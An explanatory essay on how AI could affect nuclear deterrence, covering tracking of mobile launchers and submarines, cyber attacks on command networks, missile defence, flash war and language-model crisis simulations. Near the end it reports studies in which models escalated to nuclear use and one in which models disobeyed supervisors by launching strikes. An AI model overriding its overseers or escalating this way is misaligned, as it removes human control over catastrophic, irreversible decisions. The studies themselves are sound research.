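A raid can be worthwhile even if much of it fails. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine lost one of its five planned strikes before it could launch and destroyed perhaps a dozen aircraft with 117 drones, yet Russia still suffered a serious loss. A nuclear first strike has to succeed almost everywhere, because the weapons it misses can destroy the attacker's cities. Hitting aircraft at four bases out of five, as Spiderweb did, would fall well short of that.

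Success at one base would probably be linked to success at the others, which could help or hurt the attacker. If none of the target's guards are looking for trucks, the same trick may work at every base. But discovering one truck may expose the whole operation, and a long preparation gives the target many chances to find one. An attacker planning a nuclear war would also have to consider how its opponent would react if it found drones hidden beside its bombers during a crisis.

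Parked bombers are also the easiest part of a nuclear force to destroy. They have thin skins and full fuel tanks, and satellites can photograph them. A small drone cannot break open a missile silo, and an attacker must find submarines at sea and mobile missiles before it can attack them with any weapon. A drone attack on the airfields would also face the timing problem that protected the Cold War mix of forces, since the explosions could alert the missile crews. The attacker might hope that the crews would take the attack for a conventional raid, as Russia did in 2025, but it might not survive if it were wrong.

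The raids still matter even though the missiles survived. Small drones can damage submarines in port, as well as the radars, antennas and command aircraft that warning and launch orders depend on. They can do this without a missile launch that early-warning satellites would detect. Spiderweb also reached bases thousands of kilometres from Ukraine, so a country can no longer assume its interior is safe just because enemy bombers could not get there undetected.

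The danger is greatest for a country with a small force. Twelve aircraft were a minor loss to Russia's arsenal, but they would be 60 per cent of a force of 20 nuclear-armed aircraft at two airfields. A country with such a force would have good reason to scatter its aircraft at the first sign of a crisis. If it also loaded weapons onto them, its rival might mistake the precaution for preparation to attack.

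## Could AI find and disable the nuclear forces that are meant to survive?

Small drones can destroy bombers on an airfield, but a government that wanted to disarm a major nuclear power would also have to deal with its silos, submarines and truck-mounted missiles. In a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three routes by which it might try:

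- destroying the whole arsenal, in what strategists call a "splendid first strike"
- disabling nuclear command and control, so that no order to retaliate reaches the weapons
- building missile defences that can stop whatever the rival still manages to fire

An attacker could combine the three routes. If it had good interceptors, its first strike wouldn't have to destroy every missile, and delaying the defender's order to retaliate would give it more time to hunt for launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI could help with all three but doubt that it would make any of them reliable. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming attack could become realistic by the mid-2030s for a country with a large lead in AI.

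### Mobile launchers

Russia and China keep some of their long-range missiles on large trucks. The crews can hide them in tunnels or under bridges and netting, and move them at night or under cloud cover. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, estimated from photographs that the truck for China's DF-31 missile is about 18 metres long and weighs about 56 tonnes when loaded, close to the legal limits for ordinary Chinese roads. He inferred that China may have accepted a shorter range and a smaller warhead so that the missile could use those roads.

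To destroy a launcher on the move, an attacker must complete a chain of steps:

1. A satellite, drone or other sensor records the launcher.
2. An analyst or a computer program picks it out from ordinary trucks and decoys.
3. Commanders receive the location and decide to fire.
4. A weapon flies to the target.

If the launcher keeps moving at 50 km/h, after 15 minutes it could be anywhere within 12.5 km of where it started, an area of about 490 square km (π × 12.5²). The area grows with the square of the delay.

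| Delay from detection to impact | Furthest the launcher could be | Area it could be in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.2 km | about 55 square km |
| 15 minutes | 12.5 km | about 490 square km |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | about 1,960 square km |
| 75 minutes | 62.5 km | about 12,300 square km |

These areas are upper limits because a launcher has to follow winding roads. Doubling its speed has the same effect as doubling the delay. Winter-Levy mentions faster driving as a cheap countermeasure, though it makes accidents more likely.

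AI would mainly help by recognising launchers faster. According to Winter-Levy, the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and pictures of Chinese launchers on parade could help to train the software. Suppose that recognising a launcher takes an hour, and that the decision to fire and the missile's flight take another 15 minutes. The launcher could then be anywhere in an area of 12,300 square km. Software that recognised it instantly would cut that area to 490 square km, a twenty-fifth of the size. Better recognition could not reduce the area further, because the remaining 15 minutes are taken up by the decision to fire and the missile's flight.

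An area of 490 square km would still take many warheads to cover. If one warhead could destroy a launcher anywhere within 50 square km, an illustrative figure, the attacker would need at least ten warheads for each launcher and 200 for a force of 20. One convincing decoy for every real launcher would double that to 400.

Li made a more careful calculation for a Chinese force of about 20 mobile missiles, assuming that American missiles fired from submarines would arrive in 14 minutes. Although he chose assumptions that favoured China, he found that the United States had enough warheads to destroy all 20 if it knew where each one was at the start. The launchers could not escape by driving away during the attack, so their survival depended on whether the United States could find them beforehand. Li doubted that a proposed set of American radar satellites could track them persistently if China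 took fairly simple countermeasures. The same number of warheads could destroy a smaller share of the force today, because China now has hundreds of missiles.

Later work on radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night, reached a similar conclusion. In *Hide and Seek* (2021), MacDonald simulated attacks on mobile launchers and found that tracking them would take 50 or more satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars. The defender could defeat such a system with countermeasures that were cheap or that it already had, so MacDonald thought the satellites were unlikely to undermine stability.

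A missile that could receive new directions in flight would remove much of the remaining uncertainty. But the attacker would need an unbroken view of every launcher and a working link to every missile. A launcher's crew could interrupt that view by driving into a tunnel. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz writes that a plan to track and strike in real time "places a lot of faith in uncertain technologies".

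Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is more optimistic about the attacker's chances. He says that a country could build satellites to track trucks continuously across a continent-sized rival, even without an advantage in AI, and that the United States plans to launch the first of a new series in 2028. He agrees that a defender could respond within months by covering roads with metal mesh and opaque fabric and by building decoys. But he argues that each such measure confines the launchers to expensive covered routes, so that the force eventually loses the low cost and mobility it started with. That would be a loss for the defender, but an attacker facing a few hundred miles of covered road would still have to guess which stretch to hit.

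Pimpale also points out that both countries normally keep these launchers in garrisons, at known locations, and send them out only in a crisis. An attacker that achieved complete surprise would not have to track them. Either country can fix this without new technology by keeping some launchers on the road in peacetime, but doing so would cause more wear and more accidents, and might alarm its rival.

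### Submarines at sea

Seawater blocks radio waves, so radar is almost useless under water and navies mostly listen for submarines. Low-pitched sound travels a long way, but conditions in the ocean distort it, merchant ships add noise, and modern submarines make very little. The US Navy's success in finding Soviet submarines during the Cold War depended partly on the submarines being noisy and using narrow passages. Pimpale thinks the navy has probably lost the ability to find Russian and Chinese submarines as successfully. He quotes a retired naval intelligence officer who said in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the navy to be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began.

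AI could help find submarines by combining several weak signs into a stronger judgement, a technique called sensor fusion. A submarine's steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, for instance, and its movement may leave a faint surface wake that satellite radar can detect. Software could combine these signs with sonar, intercepted messages and records of past patrols.

In a simple example, a navy divides a stretch of ocean into a million patches, ten of which contain a submarine. Its sensor detects a submarine 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm in one out of every thousand empty patches. The sensor will detect about nine of the submarines and give about 1,000 false alarms. If the navy acts only when a second, independent sensor of the same quality also detects something, the false alarms drop to about one, but it finds only about eight of the submarines. Good software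 can use the sensor data more finely than this, but it still has to trade false alarms against missed submarines.

The benefit shrinks if the same trick fools both sensors. A steel decoy that played recordings of a submarine might deceive both a magnetic detector and a sonar.

Each sensor also has physical limits. The magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so doubling the range cuts it to an eighth. Satellite lasers cannot penetrate cloud or sea ice, and a submarine that stays deep and moves slowly leaves less of a wake. Software that separates faint signals from noise still cannot recover a signal that never reaches the sensor. Pimpale accepts that no single method would be enough and that no country can find all of another's submarines today.

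Uncrewed underwater vehicles could carry sensors closer to the submarines. They might also follow a submarine for weeks, as American attack submarines once did. The Atlantic Council's *In defense of the US maintaining a balanced nuclear triad* warns that uncrewed vessels could make American submarines "incrementally easier to find, fix, and track". But American submarines can hide in many millions of square km of ocean, and searching it would take a lot of vehicles. A vehicle that could detect a quiet submarine 5 km away would cover about 79 square km, so watching just one million square km continuously would take nearly 13,000 of them.

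These vehicles also have trouble with power and communication. Batteries run down quickly, while diesel engines run longer but make noise. On a small vehicle, the sensors sit close to the motor and pick up its sound. A vehicle that finds a submarine has to report the position, but radio messages cannot travel through deep water, and a loud sound signal could reveal the vehicle. AI could help it search and navigate without orders from a distant operator, but would help less with the limits on size, weight and power. Horowitz expects real-time tracking to remain difficult because of those limits.

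Seabed sensors would have a much smaller area to search at chokepoints, the narrow passages that some submarines must use. Horowitz notes that British and Chinese submarines both have to use known chokepoints, but he thinks that even there a navy would need so many sensors that it would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI. A sensor in a passage also shows only where a submarine was as it passed. At 10 km/h, the submarine could be 240 km away a day later, so the attacker would still have to follow it.

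Russia and China keep their missile submarines mostly in protected waters close to home, as the Soviet Union eventually did. An attacker then has a smaller area to search, but operating there is harder. The defender can hunt for the attacker's vehicles, cut the cables of the attacker's sensors and use its own sensor network to check whether anything is following its submarines.

### The chance of finding every submarine

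Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every submarine at nearly the same time. Suppose ten are at sea and the attacker has an independent 0.9 chance of finding and destroying each. Its chance of destroying all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Raising the chance for each submarine to 0.99 would be a remarkable technical achievement, but the attacker would still face about a one-in-ten risk that at least one survived.

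The attacker's chance of destroying all ten submarines depends heavily on how many are at sea. If only three are on patrol, and the attacker is sure of destroying those in port and has a 0.9 chance of destroying each one at sea, its chance of destroying all ten is 0.73. Sending the other seven to sea in a crisis cuts that to 0.35.

As with the Cold War fleets, independence is the doubtful assumption, because submarines of the same design share the same weaknesses. Suppose a new kind of sensor has a 90 per cent chance of working and, if it works, finds all ten. The attacker's chance against each submarine is still 0.9, but its chance against the whole fleet rises from 0.35 to 0.9. The chance that all ten submarines survive also rises, from about one in ten billion to one in ten. A shared weakness therefore makes both complete success and complete failure more likely for the attacker.

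The attacker could not be sure of these probabilities either. It can practise following one submarine, but not destroying a whole fleet. Suppose it estimates a 0.99 chance of destroying each submarine, but also a one-in-five chance that the rival has a secret countermeasure that cuts this to 0.5. The chance of destroying all ten then drops from 0.90 to about 0.72. Tom Stefanick, whose research Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least the next 20 years.

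### Command networks

A state that cannot find all of a rival's weapons might try to stop the order to use them. In the United States, detecting an attack and sending that order depend on more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks AI might help an attacker follow mobile command posts, target airborne ones and disable warning satellites. AI would help little against command bunkers as much as 700 metres underground, because an attacker may already know where they are and even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them.

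Cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten these networks, and also the hardest to judge from outside. Pimpale points to Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that can find software vulnerabilities. He thinks attackers probably couldn't take over a launch-on-warning system, which would fire on sensor evidence before an incoming strike landed. But they might confuse it, delay it or make its owners doubt what it showed.

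Winter-Levy sees three obstacles. Governments protect these networks more carefully than almost any others, with separate links, different software and some equipment that is not digital. An attacker would probably need to stay inside the network for a long time, and a defender who discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The attacker also could not test its malware on the real network, only on a copy built from incomplete knowledge of a secret system, and would have to hope that it worked the first time.

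A successful cyber attack might still only delay retaliation. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and Russia's Perimeter system serves a similar purpose. The delay helps an attacker only if it can use the time to destroy more weapons, which it would still have to find.

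### Missile defences

Missile defences would have to stop any missiles that survived. In less than half an hour, the defender would have to detect the launch, predict the path of missiles travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish the warheads from the decoys and hit each warhead with an interceptor.

Pimpale credits the United States with 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of stopping a warhead. If the United States fired four at each warhead, and each interceptor succeeded or failed independently, it would stop about 96 per cent of the warheads it engaged. But it would have enough interceptors to engage only 11 warheads, and its chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 per cent. One surviving submarine could fire many times more than 11 warheads.

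AI could help missile defences predict flight paths more accurately and help engineers design lighter interceptors. It could also help tell real warheads from decoys, but it would need accurate data on how a rival's decoys behave. That data would come largely from watching the rival's missile tests, and Winter-Levy notes that the rival could change its tests to mislead the software. He says an American system could cost about 3.5 trillion dollars over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb that agents had smuggled into the country.

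### The dispute over an AI lead

Pimpale accepts most of these difficulties but thinks they are ultimately problems of cost. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor needed to stop it costs 10 million, the missile's owner can outbuild the defence. But if AI lets the leading country make interceptors for 100,000 dollars while its rival still pays 1 million for each missile, the leading country can outbuild its rival. The same lead would make satellites and underwater vehicles cheaper, so the country could try several ways of countering its rival's nuclear forces at once.

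This example requires the price of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale's article forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, which would only bring the interceptor's price down to that of the missile. The attacker would also have to fire at decoys, which cost much less than missiles.

Even a tenfold cost reduction looks hard to achieve on his evidence. He examined the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development made up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. The rest went on production, including materials and technicians' wages. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales work for nothing, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three.

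Pimpale answers that the price of the components these companies buy also includes a lot of office work. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over 100,000 dollars even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Makers sell few star trackers, so the price of each has to cover a large share of the design and testing. AI could reduce the design cost, but it would do less for tests that need real equipment. Pimpale concedes in the longer essay that research eventually has to wait for experiments.

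Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that defenders will respond, often with simple methods. A country does not need the best AI to put netting over a road or build a dummy truck. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that AI may help the side that is hiding. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, he thinks it could serve as a "fog of war machine" that makes military deception more effective. For example, a defender could test thousands of decoy designs against the kind of recognition software it expects an enemy to use, and build the ones that fool it. This would help a defender less if its AI were far behind the enemy's, which is the situation Pimpale's argument is about.

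The disagreement is about whether the leading country can deploy new sensors and interceptors faster than its rival can adapt. Horowitz expects tracking to remain difficult but accepts that the risk would be greater if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts assume. Winter-Levy also thinks dangerous windows of vulnerability could open if AI progress outpaced a rival's response, and he does not rule out progress that fast. Pimpale assumes the leader's AI will let it answer each countermeasure before the rival can produce another.

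His own estimates differ for launchers and submarines. A defender could cover roads and build decoys within months, while the attacker's satellites would take at least a year or two. For submarines, he thinks a leading country could build a useful surveillance system in two to four years, while a new class of submarine would take at least five to seven. A navy could change its patrols and deploy decoys sooner, but it would have to use submarines designed before the new sensors existed.

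The defender also has to notice that it needs to adapt. It would almost certainly notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors. But Winter-Levy warns that it might not notice if the United States began using much better software to analyse data that US sensors already collected. This is the most worrying case for stability because the defender might do nothing until it was too late. The software would, however, be limited to what those sensors had recorded.

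Even if the technology worked, a military would have to test it, write new plans around it and persuade a political leader to rely on it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Acting on it would mean launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on a claim nobody could test. Winter-Levy adds that the United States, while it was the only country with nuclear weapons, did not attack the Soviet Union. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the American arsenal was small in those years.

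Strategists also disagree about how much of a rival's arsenal an attacker would need to destroy. If a rival has 300 missiles, destroying 90 per cent of them leaves 30. According to Winter-Levy, most academic strategists think that 30 would still be devastating, so destroying the other 270 hardly matters. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could change a government's decisions well before it made a perfect strike possible. Pimpale's argument also assumes that an imperfect first strike could be enough, because he expects missile defences to deal with the weapons it missed. He adds that more accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads and might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make a strike easier for a leader to contemplate.

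### Acting before the breakthrough

A government that fears losing its deterrent may act before its rival has any new capability. The danger is that waiting will leave the government exposed later, whereas in Ellsberg's calculation the danger was that the rival might attack while the government waited. Suppose the government rates the harm of acting now at 20 and the harm of losing its deterrent at 100. If acting were sure to prevent the loss, it would be worthwhile once the government put the chance of that loss above 20 per cent. If acting would only halve the chance, the threshold would rise to 40 per cent.

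A government can make this calculation even if its rival's project doesn't work. It may put the chance at 50 per cent because of a boastful speech, a misleading intelligence report or a secret programme that is failing. Horowitz argues that people tend to overestimate a new technology in its early years. The leading country may then trust its sensors too much and take more risks, while its rival may fear those sensors more than it should.

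*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) warned that losing secure retaliatory forces could create "dangerous escalatory pressures". Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in 2025, applied this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. They argued that the winner of the race to build AGI will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, and that if AGI does disrupt deterrence, countries will take high-risk steps to keep their ability to retaliate, whoever is winning the race.

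An early nuclear attack is the least likely of these steps, because the rival can still retaliate and the attack would bring on the disaster the government feared. The government is more likely to build more missiles, disperse them, interfere with the rival's satellites or rely more on launch on warning. Pimpale expects major powers to take such measures before anyone has finished the systems that worry them. Some of these measures would make a first strike harder, but they could also look like preparations for war or make an accident more likely. Winter-Levy shares this concern, even though he expects most arsenals to remain able to retaliate.

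Decision-makers who think the nuclear competition favours them can also find it harder to compromise in a crisis, as Li argued about a possible confrontation over Taiwan. He wrote that China worries more about nuclear coercion than about an actual attack. A country that thought the United States could disarm it might have to give way to threats, even if no American president would carry them out. It would therefore have a reason to restore its deterrent before the next dispute.

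### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some proposals target the AI projects themselves. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, proposed a strategy they called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Perry World House describes their concern that superintelligent AI, far more capable than any person, could give one power a chance to launch a disarming strike. They argued that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could begin with covert cyber attacks and go as far as strikes on data centres. If every leading country expected this, none would gain by racing ahead.

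The proposal has some attractions. A data centre is large and much harder to hide than a submarine. Sabotaging a training run might delay a project without killing anyone. It might also give a country that is behind in AI an alternative to building hundreds more missiles or putting its forces on higher alert.

The main objection is that sabotage has to come early, when the evidence to justify it is weakest. Pimpale argues that it works only before the leader's advantage becomes overwhelming, because after that the leader will already have trained the AI that matters. But that early, a rival can't easily tell a bid for dominance from ordinary commercial research. It may be too late to stop the project if it waits for proof, but acting on suspicion may mean attacking a country that had no such plan. More destructive sabotage is more likely to stop a project, but Pimpale thinks attacks on data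 centres or researchers would probably start a war.

A government with secure nuclear weapons can wait for proof of an attack, but one that relies on sabotage must strike before the danger is certain. Its targets also become harder to destroy as the rival protects, copies or moves them, so each side would have a reason to act before the other's data centres were well defended.

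## Does combat at machine speed make unintended war more likely?

A government whose forces could not survive an attack has to respond before the attack lands. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling called this pressure the "premium on haste", meaning the advantage of starting the war, or of retaliating very quickly if the other side starts it. He thought it the worst thing anyone could build into a military force, because a leader in a hurry cannot wait to find out whether an alarm is real. AI can speed up sensing, decisions and weapons, which could add to the pressure, or relieve it by giving leaders a reliable assessment sooner.

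Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguish two kinds of unintended escalation in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts deliberately but does not foresee that it will cross a rival's threshold, and accidental when it results from a mistaken or unauthorised act. For example, American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional attacks. An enemy that disabled them to win a conventional battle might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike, which could lead to inadvertent escalation. A launch caused by a false alarm would be accidental escalation.

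### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them the system had malfunctioned. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz calls this the most prominent public example of a machine error that nearly triggered nuclear war.

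Petrov later gave several reasons for doubting the warning, though he admitted that he had not been sure at the time that it was false. He expected a real surprise attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate with almost everything it had. The satellite system was new, and he did not fully trust it. Ground radars, which could detect missiles only after they rose above the horizon, showed nothing. Investigators eventually blamed the false alarm on sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

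The effect of automation would have depended on which step the Soviet Union had automated. Automatic reporting would have passed the alarm to the leadership, who could still have waited for the radars. Automatic launch on satellite evidence alone would have started a nuclear war because of reflected sunlight. A system that also required radar confirmation would not have launched. Programmers could have turned Petrov's reasoning into a rule to ignore any attack by fewer than, say, 20 missiles. But they would have had to think of it beforehand, and an enemy that learned of the rule could have aimed 19 missiles at Soviet command posts.

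It is hard to say how close the world came to war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might also have judged the alarm to be false. But they would have been deciding at a tense time, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner with 269 people aboard less than four weeks earlier.

The political situation affects how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose a warning system detects every attack but also gives one false alarm every ten years, and that in normal times a real attack comes once in a hundred years. Only one alarm in eleven would be real, so an officer who doubted every alarm would usually be right. But if the chance of an attack during one tense week is one in ten, an alarm in that week is about 98 per cent likely to be real, even though the sensor is no better. A government that overestimates the chance of attack will therefore trust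 its alarms too much.

AI would not remove this difficulty. Horowitz points out that a machine-learning warning system would have to learn from simulated nuclear attacks, because no large collection of real ones exists. A simulation might leave out details such as an unusual angle of sunlight. An enemy or a third party might also feed the system false data.

### How a flash war might start

In a "flash war", automated forces react to each other within seconds and are fighting heavily before any leader understands what has happened. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists flash war among the new risks people expect from AI.

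An unintended war might begin with two fleets of uncrewed boats patrolling close together. One boat's software misclassifies a rival boat's sudden turn as an attack and fires. The boats around the target fire back, and the first fleet's software sends in more boats. Apart from the first mistake, both fleets' software works as designed, but nobody has decided to start a battle.

As in Schelling's model of warning systems, whether the fighting grows depends on how strongly each side reacts, not on speed alone. If each side answers every shot with 0.8 shots on average, one mistaken shot leads to about five in total and the exchange dies out. If each answers with 1.2, the fortieth response contains about 1,470 shots. Speed determines whether anyone can step in before then. At five seconds per response, the fortieth comes after a little more than three minutes. If officers take an hour over each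 response, it comes after 40 hours, which gives the two governments time to talk.

Weapons also take time to reach their targets, however fast the computers that launch them. A drone flying at 150 km/h needs 20 minutes to cover 50 km. Flash war is therefore most plausible between forces that operate very close together, and in jamming and cyber attack, which can take effect almost at once.

A fast conventional battle could have nuclear consequences. Horowitz describes a fear that a country could lose so quickly that its leaders would have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. A government with that fear might adopt launch on warning or predelegation years before any battle, which would make every later false alarm more dangerous.

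### What the stock market can teach

The phrase echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. American share prices had been falling all day when an investment firm's automated program began selling futures contracts worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. These trades raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes and recovered most of that within about 20 minutes.

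An automatic safeguard called a circuit breaker helped end the crash. The Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Afterwards, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares.

The crash partly supports the fear of flash war, because the programs did serious damage together even though each followed its own rules. But the remedies needed an authority that rival militaries do not have. An exchange can pause all trading at once because every order passes through its computers. As Scharre points out in *Army of None*, war has no referee who can call a time-out. A navy that stops shooting when its enemy does not may lose its ships, and nobody can reverse that loss the way an exchange can cancel trades.

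The comparison also exaggerates the danger because high-speed traders earn money only by trading, so their programs act all day, whereas navies spend nearly all their time not shooting at each other. A navy can also build a partial circuit breaker into its own forces, such as a rule that a boat may defend itself but other boats need a person's approval to join in. This can help even if the enemy has no such rule. If one side answers each shot with an average of 1.2 shots and the other with 0.7, the product is 0.84, which is below 1, so the exchange dies out as Schelling's spiral would. However, the side with the rule may lose more boats if the attack is real.

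### RAND's wargame and Payne's simulated crises

No flash war has been recorded, so researchers have studied the danger through wargames. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) used one in which people commanded forces that included AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve. This can make a threat more credible because the player is less able to hold back, but it also makes an accident harder to stop. The study concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. RAND called the work exploratory, and a single game can show how escalation might happen but not how often it would.

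More recent experiments have replaced the players with large language models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led opposing nuclear powers through 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. When a model chose a nuclear action, even a threat, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a more extreme one. Only the side whose action was replaced was told that it was an accident.

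Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. That figure counts any action at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, and two of the higher levels are threats, so actual use may have been somewhat less common. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

Deadlines appeared to make a large difference to escalation. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with deadlines. Payne's main account attributes two of these wars to the accident rule, which raised GPT-5.2's choices to the maximum, although some of the paper's footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice. Gemini deliberately chose the third.

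The rules made these results more likely. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. In one scenario, the models were told that the side that struck first would probably survive and dominate. The deadline scenarios also had different stories from the open-ended ones, including a threat to overthrow the government, so the effect of time can't be isolated, as Payne acknowledges. The deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time the models had to think. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how models play when they are about to lose, but little about the effect of machine speed.

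### Later tests with language models

Researchers had already seen models escalate before Payne's games. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models tested escalated, and a 2025 study in which models disobeyed their supervisors' orders by launching nuclear strikes.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found less escalation in a larger test. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, each model chose from options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The models chose nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of their answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

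The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. An average game in Payne's study involved about 31 decisions by the two sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rules and how the models reacted to each other over many turns.

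A third study, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), used rules that favoured a launch even more strongly. Touchent told nine models that they were advising a nuclear-armed country in a game, that the country's leaders expected to win, and that a launch would bring immediate victory without retaliation. The results for GPT-5.2, which was also tested in the other two studies, show that a model's choices can vary with what the game rewards. It recommended a launch in at least 93 per cent of runs under every condition in Touchent's study, but almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues.

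Small changes in the instructions also changed some models' recommendations. When Touchent's scenario put the country far enough ahead to win without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 40 per cent of runs in English, but in none of the runs in Japanese. Adding an instruction to reason in English raised the English figure to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt and an instruction to reason in Japanese, the figure was 37 per cent. Several other models recommended a launch nearly every time in every language.

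*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of American business students in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students' about 17 to 33 per cent of the time. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation was not peculiar to the models. Business students are, however, a weak stand-in for national leaders.

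These results don't measure how likely a state is to use nuclear weapons. Leaders can telephone an opponent, delay a decision or ask for more evidence, and they and their families could die in the war. A language model produces its answer from patterns in text, including a large literature on nuclear strategy in which authors calmly discuss limited nuclear strikes. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.

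The experiments are better evidence about language models as advisers. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer each time on only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that another run might have produced the opposite advice.

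### Misleading advice to a human decision-maker

Jensen and colleagues count seven nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, that have promised in some form to leave the decision on nuclear use to people. Chernavskikh and Palayer are more worried about AI that leaves a person in charge but weakens that person's ability to judge. They distinguish three functions of decision-support systems:

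- **Descriptive** systems organise data into a picture of the situation.
- **Predictive** systems estimate what will happen next.
- **Prescriptive** systems recommend what to do.

A system can encourage escalation without recommending anything. Suppose its map shows the 40 enemy launchers that have left their garrisons in red and omits the 200 that have not moved. Every symbol may be accurate, but to the commander the enemy appears to be preparing to attack. Software can predict fairly well where a missile will land, because that depends on physics, but it is much less reliable at predicting intentions. It may correctly report that the launchers have left their garrisons, but it cannot determine from their positions whether the enemy wants to attack or fears being attacked.

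Automation bias, the habit of deferring to the machine, makes such errors harder to catch. Even a person who fully understands the system may not have time to check it. The problem predates modern AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew shot it down, killing both airmen.

People can also misread correct information from a machine. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had only minutes to decide. Although more doubt about the machine might have saved the Tornado, the *Vincennes* crew might have avoided their mistake by paying more attention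 to Aegis.

Horowitz describes a cycle in which users' trust in a technology doesn't match its performance. Early on, people tend to expect more than the technology can deliver, and automation bias is most dangerous then. As the technology improves, a "trust gap" may open, in which it works better than its users believe. The goal is calibration, which means trusting the technology about as much as its performance deserves. An officer who trusts a warning system too much may pass on a false alarm, while an officer who trusts it too little may waste minutes rechecking a correct warning.

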